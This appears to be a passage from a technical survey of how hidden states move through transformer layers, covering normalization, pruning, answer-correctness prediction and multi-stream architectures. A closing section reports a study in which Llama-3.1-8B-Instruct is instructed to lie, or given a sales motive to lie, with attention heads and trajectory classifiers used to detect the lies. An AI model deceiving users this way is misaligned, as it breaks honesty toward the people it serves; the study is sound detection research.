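| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | Before each sublayer | One after the other | Embedding plus position vector |
| Pythia | LayerNorm | Before each sublayer | In parallel | Embedding |
| Llama 2 and 3 | RMSNorm | Before each sublayer | One after the other | Embedding |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | RMSNorm | Before each sublayer | One after the other | Embedding |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | RMSNorm | Before and after each sublayer | One after the other | Embedding times √d |
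| OLMo 2 and 3 | RMSNorm | After each sublayer | One after the other | Embedding |

Gemma multiplies the embedding by a constant factor, which makes the first step look smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, the factor is 48, the square root of the model's 2,304 dimensions. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and the first block adds an update of length 24 at right angles to it. The update turns the state by 88° without the scaling and by 27° with it. Measurements should use the state that enters the first block, because the output of the embedding matrix may not include the factor.

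In Gemma and OLMo, a norm placed after a sublayer rescales the sublayer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. The length of the rescaled output is at most √d times the largest gain. If all the gains equal g, the length is exactly g√d for every token, so the displacement curve largely reflects the learned gains.

This limit may help explain why the first token's state stays fairly short in OLMo-2-7B, while in Llama-3.1-8B it grows to hundreds of times the length of the other tokens' states. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 has the same kind of norm, and the first token still distorted Gahtan and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-12b.

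OLMo 2 and 3 don't normalize the hidden state before each sublayer, so its length affects their updates more than it does in Llama. In Llama, doubling every state leaves a block's update almost unchanged. The attention output in OLMo 2 also stays almost the same, because the model normalizes the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, and the output norm removes the remaining factor of two. But the MLP is nonlinear, so doubling its input can change the direction of its output. Comparing states only by angle therefore misses changes in length that can affect the output of OLMo's MLPs.

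LayerNorm subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, so the part of the state that is equal in all coordinates can't affect any sublayer in GPT-2 or Pythia. The usual distances and angles still include this part. If it has length 6 and stays fixed from one layer to the next while the rest of the state, of length 8, turns by 30°, the measured step angle is only 24°. Subtracting each state's own coordinate average before measuring corrects this, but would be wrong for models with RMSNorm, where that part can affect the sublayers.

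Model families also differ in how they store RMSNorm gains. Gemma stores each gain as its difference from 1, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model that uses this "zero-centered" form throughout. To undo the final norm in such a model, a researcher first has to add 1 to the stored values.

In Llama, the MLP in each block can use what attention has just added, but Pythia runs the two sublayers in parallel, so its MLP can't use attention's output until the next block. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B rejoins split words in two steps within one block, which would take two blocks in Pythia. Llama 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 blocks, but Llama's contain 64 successive sublayers, while Pythia's contain 32 parallel pairs.

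A model's width also affects the length of its hidden states. If coordinates are typically the same size in two models, a state with 4,096 dimensions is 2.3 times as long as one with 768, and its displacements between layers are larger by the same factor. Relative displacement and angles avoid this problem.

### Why smaller steps need not mean less work

Deeper models usually take smaller steps, as Liu and colleagues found in Pythia. Suppose a 12-layer and a 48-layer model both move a state by a net distance D. If each of L updates has length s, and the average cosine between pairs of updates is c, then

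D² = L · s² · (1 + (L − 1)c)

For a net distance of 12, this gives the following values:

| Average cosine, c | Step, 12 layers | Step, 48 layers | Path length, 12 layers | Path length, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated updates) | 3.46 | 1.73 | 41.6 | 83.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.78 | 0.95 | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| 1 (straight line) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 12 | 12 |

The deeper model's steps are half, a third or a quarter as long, but together they move the state just as far, and when c is below 1 its path is longer. Comparing only step lengths may therefore show that each layer does less, but not that the whole model does.

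Treating every four blocks of the deeper model as one step gives both models 12 steps. These grouped steps are the same length as the shallower model's steps when c is 0 or 1. When c is 0.05, they are shorter (2.03 against 2.78) but point in more similar directions. A comparison therefore needs to include turning angles as well as step lengths.

The angle between hidden states at consecutive layers also tends to be smaller in deeper models. If the embedding and all the block updates have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the last block turns the state by 16° in the 12-layer model and by 8° in the 48-layer one.

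### How to compare two models

Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, puts models of different depths on one axis but misaligns the blocks near each end. One block takes up 8% of the axis in a 12-layer model and 2% in a 48-layer one. If the large early change takes two blocks in both, it will cover four times as much of the axis in the shallower model. It is safer to count the first few blocks from the start and the last few from the end, and to use relative depth only for the blocks between them.

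The comparison should use the same text for both models, but their tokenizers may split it differently. A word might be one token in Gemma and three in GPT-2. Measuring at the last token of each word ensures that both models have processed the same text up to that point, and giving each word equal weight prevents words split into many tokens from counting more than others.

The hidden states should come from the same point in each model, after the whole block and before the final norm. Step angle and relative displacement are the most useful measures to report together. Raw displacement is better suited to comparisons within one model.

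Tokens from the same prompt are related, so the spread should be calculated across prompts. For two models, the most informative figure is their difference on each prompt, reported with the median and range. Comparing Llama and Gemma as families requires several models from each, however many prompts are used, because individual models also differ in size and training data.

### Three small models

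Pandey and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers. They used 150 short prompts in five groups of 30: words from one category, small rewordings such as "cat" and "a cat", analogies, reasoning problems and ambiguous words.

In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first part of the network (angles of about 70° to 57°), 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle (about 46° to 32°) and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last part (about 53° to 46°). In untrained models with the same architectures, the similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer, which suggests that training produces the pattern.

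Pandey and colleagues set the boundaries between the parts in advance, at one quarter and three quarters of each model's depth, so the agreement across the three models is not a finding. The last part covers three layers in GPT-2 and seven in Qwen2.5, too many to isolate a change in the last one or two. The sharpest turns also span the first boundary. In Qwen2.5, they occur in layers 5 to 9, and the boundary is at layer 7.

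Pandey and colleagues measured an average turning angle of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for rewordings, which they interpret as a sign that harder tasks bend the path more. But the reasoning prompts contain several sentences, and some rewordings are a single word, despite the stated length of 5 to 15 tokens. They also used one token's state for single-word concepts but averaged over all tokens for longer prompts. The difference in angle may therefore come from prompt length, from averaging, or from single-word prompts that consist only of a first token.

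The weakness of fitting PCA to layer 0 affects only their plots, not the reported distances and angles.

The "mock data" caption is a more serious problem. It belongs to a figure about ambiguous words such as "bank", in which the distance between the two meanings grows 6.5-fold, from 0.103 to 0.666. The main text presents almost the same distances for GPT-2, 0.11 and 0.67, as a real result and gives the increase as 5.6-fold, although the two numbers give 6.1. It is therefore unclear whether the reported values came from a model. Pandey and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can repeat the measurements.

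Pandey and colleagues rescaled the states to length 1, then measured the average distance between a category of prompts, such as animals, and the other prompts, minus the average distance within the category. This difference peaked at 75% to 86% of the depth in all three models and was close to zero with random category labels. Because of the rescaling, norm growth cannot produce the peak. However, the difference also rises if categories move apart while the distances within them stay the same, so it does not prove that related prompts converge. The result deserves a test on larger models.

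### Four phases from neighbour relations

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, tracked which prompts lie close to one another rather than how far each one moves. At every layer, they linked the last token's state for each of 500 prompts to its four nearest neighbours. They then looked for loops, which are closed chains of linked prompts. Any three prompts that are all linked to one another form a filled triangle, and a loop counts only if filled triangles do not cover it.

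They tracked the loops through the network by comparing each pair of consecutive layers and keeping the links present in both. This shows the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. Many short-lived loops mean that the prompts are changing neighbours quickly, and long-lived loops mean that the prompts' relative positions are stable.

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, all with 32 layers, and identified four phases:

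1. In the early layers, many loops appear and soon disappear.
2. In the middle layers, new loops are most likely to last.
3. In the later layers, most of these relations remain, with a few short-lived adjustments.
4. In the last two or three layers, many new loops appear and old ones disappear.

Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters gave similar curves. The final phase takes up less than a tenth of the network, compared with a quarter in Pandey and colleagues' division. The method also finds two phases in the layers where step angles show one long stretch of small changes.

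The size of the step angles does not determine how much neighbour relations change. If the same rotation turned every state by 40°, the step angles would be large but every prompt would keep its neighbours. If many states were almost equally far apart, tiny movements could change most of the neighbour links. Such near-equal distances may explain part of the first phase, because many of the prompts were sentences from film reviews, which often end in a full stop. In each of the four models, identical last tokens have the same embedding, so their early states may differ very little.

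The final norm may contribute to the changes in the last phase, because Gardinazzi and colleagues applied it to the output layer and its unequal gains can change which hidden states are closest to each other. The norm cannot explain changes that begin a layer or two earlier.

One experiment tested whether the phases matter for performance by removing five neighbouring layers at a time and measuring accuracy on Winogrande, a test of deciding what a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing layers after the middle had little effect, but removing the last ones also lowered accuracy.

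They also used the stability of the loops to choose which layers to remove, and compared this with earlier methods based on the similarity of a layer's input and output. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, their method did better in five, equally well in three and worse in three, including both combinations with Pythia. Neighbour relations are therefore not clearly a better guide than angles for this purpose.

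Loops were most persistent in Pythia and least persistent in Mistral. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, computer code gave a different curve from ordinary prose.

### Models with several residual streams

Some open-weight models released in 2026 have several residual streams instead of one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models. Defining a trajectory as h_0 to h_L makes the same assumption, so it does not transfer directly either.

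One replacement is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two models that use it, and Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, describes a version with four streams in GLM-5.3-Flash. The state of a token is then a matrix X with one row per stream, and each sublayer updates it as follows:

X_l = B_l X_(l−1) + C_l f_l(A_l X_(l−1))

The weights in A combine the streams into one input vector for the sublayer. The weights in C determine how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream, and the matrix B mixes the existing streams. B has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1.

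A researcher could measure layer-to-layer distances in a single stream, but they would depend on which streams the model writes to. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 dimensions. A typical sublayer effectively used about two streams. The model read mainly from the first two streams at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and mainly from the other two at 36 of the 42 in the second half. Small distances in one stream may therefore mean only that the model was using another.

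Tracking the vector that each sublayer reads has a similar problem. The four streams start out identical, but from the second layer on, the average cosine between them is 0.404. If the model switches from reading one stream to another at that angle, the recorded vector turns by 66° even if neither stream has changed.

The third option is to treat all four streams as one vector of 16,384 numbers. This keeps everything, but mixing alone can then move the vector. For example, B can swap two streams. If all four streams have the same length and pairwise cosines of 0.4, the swap gives a relative displacement of 77% without any new output from attention or the MLP.

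The average of the four streams is the closest equivalent to an ordinary trajectory. Because the columns of B add up to 1, mixing leaves the average unchanged, and each sublayer simply adds a multiple of its output:

m_l = m_(l−1) + c_l · f_l(A_l X_(l−1))

Here m is the average stream and c_l is the average of the weights in C. Averaging removes the differences between streams, which make up about 45% of the total squared length when the streams are equally long and have an average cosine of 0.404.

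Zhao and colleagues' results show why the mixing should be reported too. At each sublayer, each stream takes on average about 9% of its mixing weight from the other streams in layers 0 to 21, and about 2% in layers 22 to 42. Switching off mixing raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 41% in the earlier layers but only 1.9% in the later ones. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by 0.2%, so the useful part of the mixing is nearly the same for every token.

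A full description of an mHC model would therefore give the path of the average stream and split the movement of the whole state into the change from mixing, B_l X_(l−1) − X_(l−1), and the vectors that the sublayer adds. This split is simpler for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also has four streams but no matrix that mixes them, so the streams change only when a sublayer adds its output (Raschka, *Gated Residuals*).

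Attention residuals take a different approach. As Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts it, mHC makes the residual path wider, while attention residuals connect it across layers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which uses this design, in July 2026. *Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the input to sublayer l as a weighted average of the embedding v_0 and all earlier sublayer outputs:

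h_l = α_(0→l) v_0 + α_(1→l) v_1 + ... + α_(l−1→l) v_(l−1)

The weights depend on the token and add up to 1. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in an ordinary pre-norm model, the difference between two consecutive states is exactly the output of one sublayer. Here, the difference also includes the effect of changes in all the weights.

For example, suppose v_0, v_1 and v_2 each have length 10 and are mutually orthogonal. One sublayer's input is 0.5v_0 + 0.5v_1, and the next sublayer's input is 0.8v_0 + 0.1v_1 + 0.1v_2. The input moves by 5.1 and turns by 38°, but the new output, v_2, contributes a vector of length only 1. The rest of the movement comes from reweighting v_0 and v_1. Displacement therefore needs to be split here too, into the newest output times its weight and the effect of reweighting earlier ones.

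Large models use a version that needs fewer computing resources and divides the sublayers into groups. Outputs add up as usual within each group, and the weighted average combines the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model in which each group covers four transformer blocks. In the code published with *Attention Residuals*, each block returns the running total of its group, which resets to zero at the start of each group. Recording this total would show a false jump at each reset. Recording the weighted average that enters each attention sublayer avoids this. Inputs to the MLPs need a separate curve because they rely more on recent outputs, and plotting both kinds of input on one curve could produce a zigzag.

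### What recurs and what varies

The table combines results from this section and earlier ones. No study has measured all these families with the same texts, capture points and formulas, so the table is more reliable for general patterns than for exact comparisons.

| Finding | Models | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurs** | | | |
| Larger turns at both ends than in the middle | GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cosine similarity, mostly of averaged states | Pandey and colleagues |
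| Neighbours change at both ends and are more stable between them | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia | Loops in neighbour graphs | Gardinazzi and colleagues |
| One linear map fits the middle steps best | Seven Qwen and Llama models | Variance of the next state explained | Kayal and Dashti |
| States lengthen with depth | Most of more than 30 models | Length of the hidden state | Aubry and colleagues |
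| **Varies** | | | |
| Size of the final rise, from 0.48 to 22.2 | Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B | Jump rate at the last layer | Shibata and colleagues |
| Growth per layer, from 7.7% to 32.6% | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base | Length of the hidden state | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Neighbouring updates partly cancel in five of seven families | Llama 3.1 8B among them, but not GPT-2 or Phi | Cosine between updates | Patrawala and colleagues |
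| First token up to 1.5 or 310 times as long as the others | OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Ratio of state lengths | Gahtan and colleagues |
| Layers needed to rejoin split words, 1 to 5 or 5 to 10 | Twelve models with rotary or learned positions | Effect of copying sublayer outputs | Busigin and Pinter |

The smallest and largest jump rates both belong to Gemma models, so a model's family is a poor predictor of its curve. In comparisons of finished models, the effect of architecture is also hard to separate from the effects of training data and size. *Attention Residuals* comes closer to isolating it. Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models with the same data and training recipe, one with ordinary residual connections and one with attention residuals. In the ordinary model, the blocks' output vectors grew steadily longer with depth. Changing how the layers connect was enough to remove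 this steady growth, and the vectors instead grew longer within each group of layers and became shorter again at the start of the next.

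## What the measures say about what layers do

The size of a layer's update does not determine its effect on the model's answer. Suppose the last block receives the state (8, 6, −0.1), and the unembedding uses only the third coordinate, so the model chooses token A if that coordinate is positive and token B if it is negative. An update that moves the state to (−6, 8, −0.1) has length 14.1 and turns the state by 90°, but the logits stay the same because neither the third coordinate nor the length of the state has changed. An update that moves the state to (8, 6, 0.1) has length 0.2 and turns it by 1.1°, but changes the answer from B to A.

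Before the last block, a coordinate that the unembedding ignores may still affect a later block. How much an update matters therefore depends on its direction and on what the rest of the network does with it. Displacement and step angle don't measure either of these.

### Output-sensitive and output-neutral directions

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* measures sensitivity by starting at the output and working back to each layer. For a fixed text and a fixed target position, let δ be a small change to the hidden states at layer l. The calculation has three steps:

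1. The remaining blocks convert δ into a change in the logits, which is approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of the rest of the network. The average logit is subtracted first, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
2. The Fisher matrix, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, measures how much a change in the logits alters the probabilities p. For a logit change v, the number vᵀFv is the variance of v across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.
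3. The product K = JᵀFJ carries this measure back to layer l. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then about ½ δᵀKδ.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a change raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. If each token has a probability of 50%, the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, both numbers are about 25 times smaller, so the same change affects the output less when the model is confident.

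The eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues are output-sensitive directions. Directions for which Jδ is zero are output-neutral, at least for small changes. If one eigenvector's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, a step along the first has the same effect as a step ten times as long along the second.

To test this, the researchers added changes of equal length to the hidden state at each layer, some along the most sensitive directions and others at right angles to them, and measured the KL divergence at the output. The changes along the sensitive directions had effects orders of magnitude larger at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the last layers. The study covers ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Fernando and Guitchounts's displacements in the PCA plane, by contrast, followed the directions of greatest variance, whether or not the output was sensitive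 to them.

Some difference was inevitable because K selects directions by their predicted effect. The size of the difference and the small number of sensitive directions are more informative. The study estimates that number by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares, which gives 5 when five eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The estimate grows with depth but stays far below the number of dimensions. Most of a displacement therefore has little effect on the prediction in question, unless the blocks' updates are concentrated in the sensitive directions. The rest of the displacement may still affect predictions at later positions.

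K shows how much the output changes but not whether the change is an improvement. It predicted the KL divergence well for changes of moderate size. K alone predicted the loss on the actual next token much less well than the gradient did, and adding K to the gradient made almost no difference.

Size is still somewhat useful as a guide. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the updates of the least important tokens in a layer and compared ways of choosing those tokens. Scores based on K worked much better than random choice and slightly better than attention weights. Choosing tokens by the length of their hidden states worked better than K when the researchers skipped few updates, but worse when they skipped many.

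### Deleting and swapping layers

K describes small changes, but a real update in the middle of Pythia-410M is nearly half as long as the state. Deleting a layer tests the whole update at once. The deleted layer's input goes directly to the next layer, and all later layers work on the altered state.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models and, separately, swapped neighbouring layers. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. The last layers were also fragile, although swapping the final two left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

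Broadly, the hidden state changes direction most at the start and end of the network, where deleting a layer also tends to do the most damage. This match does not always hold at the end, though. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If f_1 and f_2 are the functions that compute the updates of two neighbouring blocks, the two orders give

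normal order: h + f_1(h) + f_2(h + f_1(h))

swapped order: h + f_2(h) + f_1(h + f_2(h))

Swapping two neighbouring layers barely changes the result if neither layer's update depends much on the other's, however large the updates are. So if a model is robust to such swaps, its neighbouring layers are nearly independent, which fits the averaging account of depth, but they may still contribute a lot.

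Lad and colleagues also found signs of two kinds of work in the middle layers. They trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. From about halfway, the predictions became more certain, and the MLPs contained more neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens. These neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth. Near the end, neurons that lower logits outnumbered them.

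Lad and colleagues therefore propose four stages: detokenization, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. In one test of the last stage, they ran each of five neighbouring layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of the network made the final prediction more certain than repeating earlier ones. They acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages.

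### Pruning by similarity

If the layers that turn the hidden state least also contribute least to the model's output, engineers can shrink the model by deleting them. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer by 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output, which is twice the average angular displacement. It then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without further training.

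*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also uses cosine similarity, because Euclidean distance tends to be smaller in early layers and the dot product larger in late ones, so either would bias the choice of layers by depth.

Men and colleagues removed about 27% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B in this way. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Full model | Pruned model |
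|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.39 | 43.96 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.62 | 74.71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 71.26 | 53.02 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 64.62 | 47.99 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.40 | 0.67 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 47.78 | 41.24 |

Layers with small steps could be removed without hurting scores on MMLU and BoolQ, but not on the other three tasks listed. The pruned model kept 86% of its average score, yet it could hardly summarize an article. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank given answers, whereas in a summary each wrong token affects the tokens after it. The damage also depends on the model. Llama 2 13B lost about a quarter of its parameters, but its XSum score fell only from 23.45 to 17.59.

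The average across the 13 tasks understates the harm from pruning. On two of them, CMNLI and WSC, the full Llama 2 7B already scored at about chance, so pruning could hardly lower its scores.

The last layer of Llama 2 7B fits the rule that large changes to the hidden state matter. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that this layer has the lowest cosine similarity between input and output. When Men and colleagues deleted it, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Such a sharp change in direction may not be necessary, though, since Shibata and colleagues trained models that performed well without it.

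### Where small steps are a poor guide

Within the middle layers, the step angle is a much weaker guide to a layer's importance. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted 28 middle layers one at a time in Mistral, Pythia and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They compared the change in accuracy with the cosine-based score that Men and colleagues used.

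| Model | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The negative sign means deleting a layer with a larger turn tended to lower accuracy more, as expected. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers because their importance is obvious. Including them would probably have strengthened the correlations, so these results are compatible with the rough agreement between step size and damage over the whole network.

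They also ranked the layers by cosine similarity and by loss of accuracy, and a layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. The test is strict because only exact matches count, but a random order of 28 layers would have done only slightly worse, with ranks differing in 96.4% of cases. When they ignored small differences in rank, the figure fell to 53.6%.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case in which the angle a layer turns the hidden state fails to predict the layer's importance. It turns the state very little, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, fell to chance level.

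Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that no score above zero is small enough to guarantee that a layer is dispensable. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any score above zero, they construct a transformer that answers every question correctly. Its layer with the smallest turn has exactly the chosen score, and deleting that layer makes every answer wrong. Later layers amplify that layer's small change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that do not affect the output. The proof does not show that training often produces such a network, but layer 16 of OLMo suggests that something similar can happen in practice.

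The importance of a layer also depends on the task. Deleting block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematical problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Deleting block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Cosine similarity ranks the layers in much the same order on every dataset, so the ranking cannot reflect which layers matter most for a particular task, although *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* counts this stability as an advantage.

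This limitation has affected conclusions about reasoning. Gromov and colleagues (2025) pruned models by cosine similarity and concluded that reasoning tasks need more layers than factual ones, because accuracy on reasoning fell as soon as they removed layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B but chose layers by how much deleting each one lowered accuracy on the task's training set. Accuracy on HellaSwag then stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers. Part of the early drop therefore came from removing the wrong layers. However, the comparison favours their method, because only their method uses the correct answers to the training questions.

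Deleting a layer is an imperfect test of its importance. It can exaggerate the layer's role, because later blocks receive states unlike those in training. It can also understate the role if another layer compensates. For example, if two layers do the same job, the model may be harmed only when both are deleted.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Step sizes might indicate whether a model is about to make a mistake, even if they do not identify the important layers. *Truth as a Trajectory* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers gave each model a question followed by one candidate answer at a time, and recorded the states of all tokens after every block. They computed displacement, its change from layer to layer (which they call acceleration), several measures of curvature, and the path length.

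None of these measures performed consistently across datasets. In Llama, displacement worked best, and on some benchmarks it identified the right answer more often than the model's own probabilities did. In Qwen, the measures usually beat guessing, but none came close to the model's own accuracy. Restricting the measurements to the answer's tokens or to the last token, or averaging over tokens, made the results worse.

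The researchers had more success with an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. They used it as a classifier that reads the full update vectors, including their directions. They trained it on one dataset, tested it on others, and compared it with a linear probe on a middle-layer state and two variants of their own method. The table gives each method's average accuracy on the other datasets, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B.

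| Training dataset | Probe on one layer | Updates in order | Updates without order | States in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 76.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 69.9 |

Full update vectors contain information that their lengths do not. But classifiers did better with states than with updates for two of the three training datasets, so the table offers little evidence that movement matters more than position. The two kinds of input also overlap, because a token's updates add up to the difference between its last and first recorded states. A classifier given all the updates therefore also receives much of the information in the final state.

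The benefit of order is also hard to interpret. The classifier without order has no information about which layer or token each update came from, so it may do worse for that reason rather than because the sequence matters.

With only the final token's updates, accuracy on the other datasets was 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy, close to the 76.3% with all tokens. The gap was larger after training on ARC-Challenge, at 73.7% compared with 79.3%.

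In August 2026, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* argued that updates alone don't determine what a model is computing, because the same update can mean different things in different states. For example, an update that raises the logit of "Paris" is right if the question is about the capital of France and wrong if it is about the capital of Italy. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one middle-layer state picked the right answer for 68.6% of questions, compared with 62.2% for a classifier that used only updates.

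The researchers added two limited descriptions of location to the update classifier. One replaces the state of the answer's last token with the nearest of 128 learned codes, which gives only a rough region. The other keeps the directions of the answer tokens' states at six layers but discards their lengths. On reasoning benchmarks the classifier had not trained on, these additions raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points over updates alone. Making the update classifier four times as wide did not close the gap, so classifier size alone does not explain the gain.

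The most useful location information came from layers where the state changes direction only slightly. Using six layers from the middle third of the network gave an average accuracy of 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for early layers and 69.5% for late ones. A layer can therefore be useful for predicting whether an answer is right even if it hardly moves the state.

It is less clear whether the update classifier outperforms a linear probe. *Truth as a Trajectory* reported a lead of almost nine points for updates, but in a later study, after training on ARC-Challenge, the update classifier scored 63.2% on the other benchmarks and the probe scored 64.1%. The two studies used different benchmarks, and the later one chose the best layer for the probe instead of always using the middle one. With the other five training datasets, the update classifier still scored higher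 than the probe.

On three tests in which the wrong answers differ from the right one by a single fact, the model's most probable answer was right more often than the combined classifier's choice. The classifier only chooses among given answers, so the results do not show that it could judge a single answer without alternatives. Even an accurate classifier would not show that the model uses the same information to produce its answer.

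### Directions for truth that rotate

*Representations in Motion* tracks how a model represents truth from layer to layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, the researchers subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They do this once with prompts that ask the model to be honest and once with prompts that tell it to lie, then measure the angle between the two directions.

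In the early layers where true and false statements first separate, the directions for honesty and lying are almost parallel. From about layer 9 they rotate apart until they are perpendicular, and then nearly opposite. A similar rotation appears when the model has to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it has to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint. The angle here compares two kinds of prompt at one layer, whereas a step angle compares one token at two layers.

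The final reversal is partly expected. The researchers kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so a true statement led to the answer "True" in one condition and "False" in the other. If the last layers mainly represent the answer the model is about to give, the two directions must be nearly opposite in those layers.

Simple addition could also produce the gradual change before that. Suppose the honest direction is t + a and the lying direction is t − a, where t represents whether the statement is true, a represents the answer, and the two are at right angles. Then

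cosine = (‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

The cosine is 1 when a is zero, 0 when a is as long as t, and −0.8 when a is three times as long. The directions appear to rotate away from each other as the layers add more of a, although the direction of t does not change.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce the lie. They ran the model on honest prompts but replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention sublayer, with their average outputs from lying prompts. Most heads had little effect on their own, but a few in the middle layers had a large effect. Replacing a handful of these together produced most of the change in the answer and also increased the rotation. Replacing the same number of random heads changed almost nothing in the answer or the rotation.

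The researchers infer that the rotation and the answer have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the answer. The addition example shows how this could happen, since heads that add *a* would change both. To test whether the rotation itself affects the answer, researchers would have to prevent the rotation while leaving those heads active and see whether the model still lies.

They also followed single prompts by projecting each state onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed lies. A classifier using these paths could tell honest answers, successful lies and failed lies apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 77% with instructions it had not seen in training, and 68% when the model had a motive to lie, such as closing a sale, but no instruction to do so. The paths therefore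 help predict what the model will do, but some of the signal depends on wording and situation.

### The evidence each claim needs

Claims about trajectories range from descriptions of a path to statements about causes, and the stronger ones need more than distances and angles.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The middle layers turn the state less than the first and last ones | Angles for individual tokens, from states before the final norm, compared with a random baseline | Found in several model families, but the size of the last turn varies |
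| Correlation | Layers with smaller turns matter less | Step angle and loss of accuracy for every layer on several tasks, with the middle layers reported separately | Roughly true of the ends compared with the middle, but weak within the middle (Hinostroza and colleagues) |
| Prediction | The path reveals whether an answer is right | Tests on new datasets, and comparisons with a single state and with the model's own probabilities | Step lengths are inconsistent and full updates do better (*Truth as a Trajectory*); adding location helps further (*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*) |
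| Intervention | A direction matters to the output | Changes of equal length in that direction and in others | Large differences between directions, for small changes (*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*) |
| Intervention | A model can do without a layer | Deletion of the layer, alone and with others, on every kind of task the model has to perform | Often true for multiple-choice questions, but pruning can ruin summaries (Men and colleagues) |
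| Intervention | A rotating truth direction causes the model to lie | A change to the rotation alone, with the heads that drive the lie left as they are | Only a common cause so far (*Representations in Motion*) |
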